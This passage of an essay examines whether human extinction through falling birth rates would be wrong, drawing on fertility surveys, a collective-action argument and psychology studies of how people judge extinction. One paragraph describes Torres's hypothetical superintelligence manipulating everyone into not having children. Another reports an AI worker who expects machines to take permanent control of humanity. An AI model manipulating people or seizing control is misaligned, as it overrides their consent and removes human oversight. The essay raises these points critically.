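Under an equivalence view, demographic extinction is excusable only if people accept it freely and don't suffer, but many people today have fewer children than they want. In 2025 the United Nations Population Fund reported on a survey of about 14,000 people in 14 countries. Of those over 50, 31 percent had fewer children than they would have liked. Money was the most common obstacle, named by 39 percent of respondents.

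People can misremember how many children they wanted, so it helps to ask them in advance. Eva Beaujouan and Caroline Berghammer (2019) studied women born in the early 1970s, comparing the number of children they intended to have when they were in their early twenties with the number they eventually had. On average, women had fewer children than they had intended in all 20 countries studied (19 European countries and the United States).

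People who have fewer children than they once wanted don't always regret it. Someone who hoped for three children at 22 may have one, enjoy a quieter life than she had imagined, and be glad she stopped. Others have fewer than they wanted because they never find a partner or start trying too late. If housing or job losses stopped people from having families, the decline would be even less of a free choice.

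Giving everyone the number of children they want might not prevent extinction. If it raised fertility from 1.5 to 1.8 children per woman, the population would take about 3,700 years to shrink from 10 billion people to one, instead of about 1,700. Part of the decline happens because obstacles keep people from having the children they want, and the rest because people want too few to replace themselves.

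Even if every couple freely chose how many children to have, they might not want the society that resulted. Suppose each couple would pay $100,000 to live in a society that wasn't dying out, and that one more child would cost them $50,000 more than they felt it was worth. If all couples had that child, society would stop dying out and each couple would be $50,000 better off. But one couple's child makes no noticeable difference to the population, so each couple can save $50,000 by not having it. If they all do this, society keeps dying out and every couple is worse off than if they had all had the child.

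The long timescale makes the problem worse, because people having small families today won't be alive in a thousand years, and those who will face the end have no say in what happens now. Humanity could die out without any generation deciding on it, if each has somewhat fewer children than the last for reasons that seem sensible at the time.

Sidgwick's talk of a crime doesn't fit extinction through low birth rates well, because there may be nobody who committed it. A couple who stop at one child aren't responsible for what billions of others do, and forcing them to have another would itself be a serious wrong. If nobody chose the outcome, it makes more sense to look for ways to help people who want children than to blame people who don't.

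Machines could make consent harder to judge. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone that having children is wrong, after which humanity dies out over 120 years. If the arguments were good and people were free to reject them, the extinction would not be wrong on an equivalence view. But a superintelligence might be able to make almost anything sound convincing, so people could not easily tell whether it had reasoned with them or manipulated them. Putting a sterilising drug in the water supply would kill nobody, but it would clearly violate consent, because it would override the wishes of everyone who hoped for a child.

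The people building AI may not feel they are choosing either outcome. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with a worker at a large AI company who expects machines to take permanent control of humanity's future. He says this isn't the outcome he prefers, but he sees no other option. One conversation can't show how common this attitude is, but it illustrates how people could bring about a handover they would rather avoid.

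### How other people judge extinction

Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because survivors could rebuild and have a long future.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested whether people find extinction uniquely bad. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe affecting 80 percent of people, and one affecting everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. These participants then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. Choosing the last two counted as finding extinction uniquely bad.

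Researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to different versions of the question and repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. They gave only the first and last versions to 196 Oxford students. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% |
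| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Catastrophe sterilises people | 47% | 29% | – |
| Kills people, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – |
| Kills people, but any survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The sterilisation version comes closest to demographic extinction. British participants were twice as likely to treat the end of humanity as a special loss when it didn't involve billions of deaths. The increase among American participants was smaller and could have been due to chance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences.

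The experiment doesn't show whether people think sterilisation is less bad than killing, because each participant saw only one version. Someone could think the step from 80 to 100 percent matters most in the sterilisation case and still consider mass murder far worse. Forced sterilisation is also a poor stand-in for low birth rates that people bring about themselves.

In a smaller study, 71 people who saw reducing existential risk as the most important cause answered either the first version or the last, utopian one. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86 percent found extinction uniquely bad in the first version and 95 percent in the utopian one. The people most worried about extinction judge it very differently from the public. That might be because they have thought about it more, or because the cause attracts people who already hold this view.

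The researchers also asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint, so on average participants didn't strongly agree with either Geruso and Spears or Narveson. Participants who expected a better future tended to think extinction would be worse.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that in two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66 to 70 percent of people thought extinction within about a century would be bad, 21 to 27 percent called it neither good nor bad, and fewer than 10 percent called it good. In the United States, people judged a painful extinction to be worse than a painless one, but on average still thought a painless one would be bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly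 included the loss of human progress and a duty to protect future generations, as well as the pain of the people dying.

That is evidence that most people don't hold a pure equivalence view. But most participants were imagining a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused great suffering. Low birth rates couldn't cause extinction within a century, and participants might be much less troubled by an extinction in the year 3600.

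A newer poll, by Blue Rose Research, asked just over 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies present as successes. Teslo (2026) reports in *Building an unpopular world* that 67 percent had a negative view of a future run by AI, 59 percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 72 percent opposed legal rights for AI. Few of the respondents seem ready to accept machines as humanity's descendants.

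The poll concerned futures in which people survive, so respondents may have been objecting to being ruled by machines. Someone who would hate to live under a superintelligence could still be glad that something would remember humanity if people were dying out anyway.
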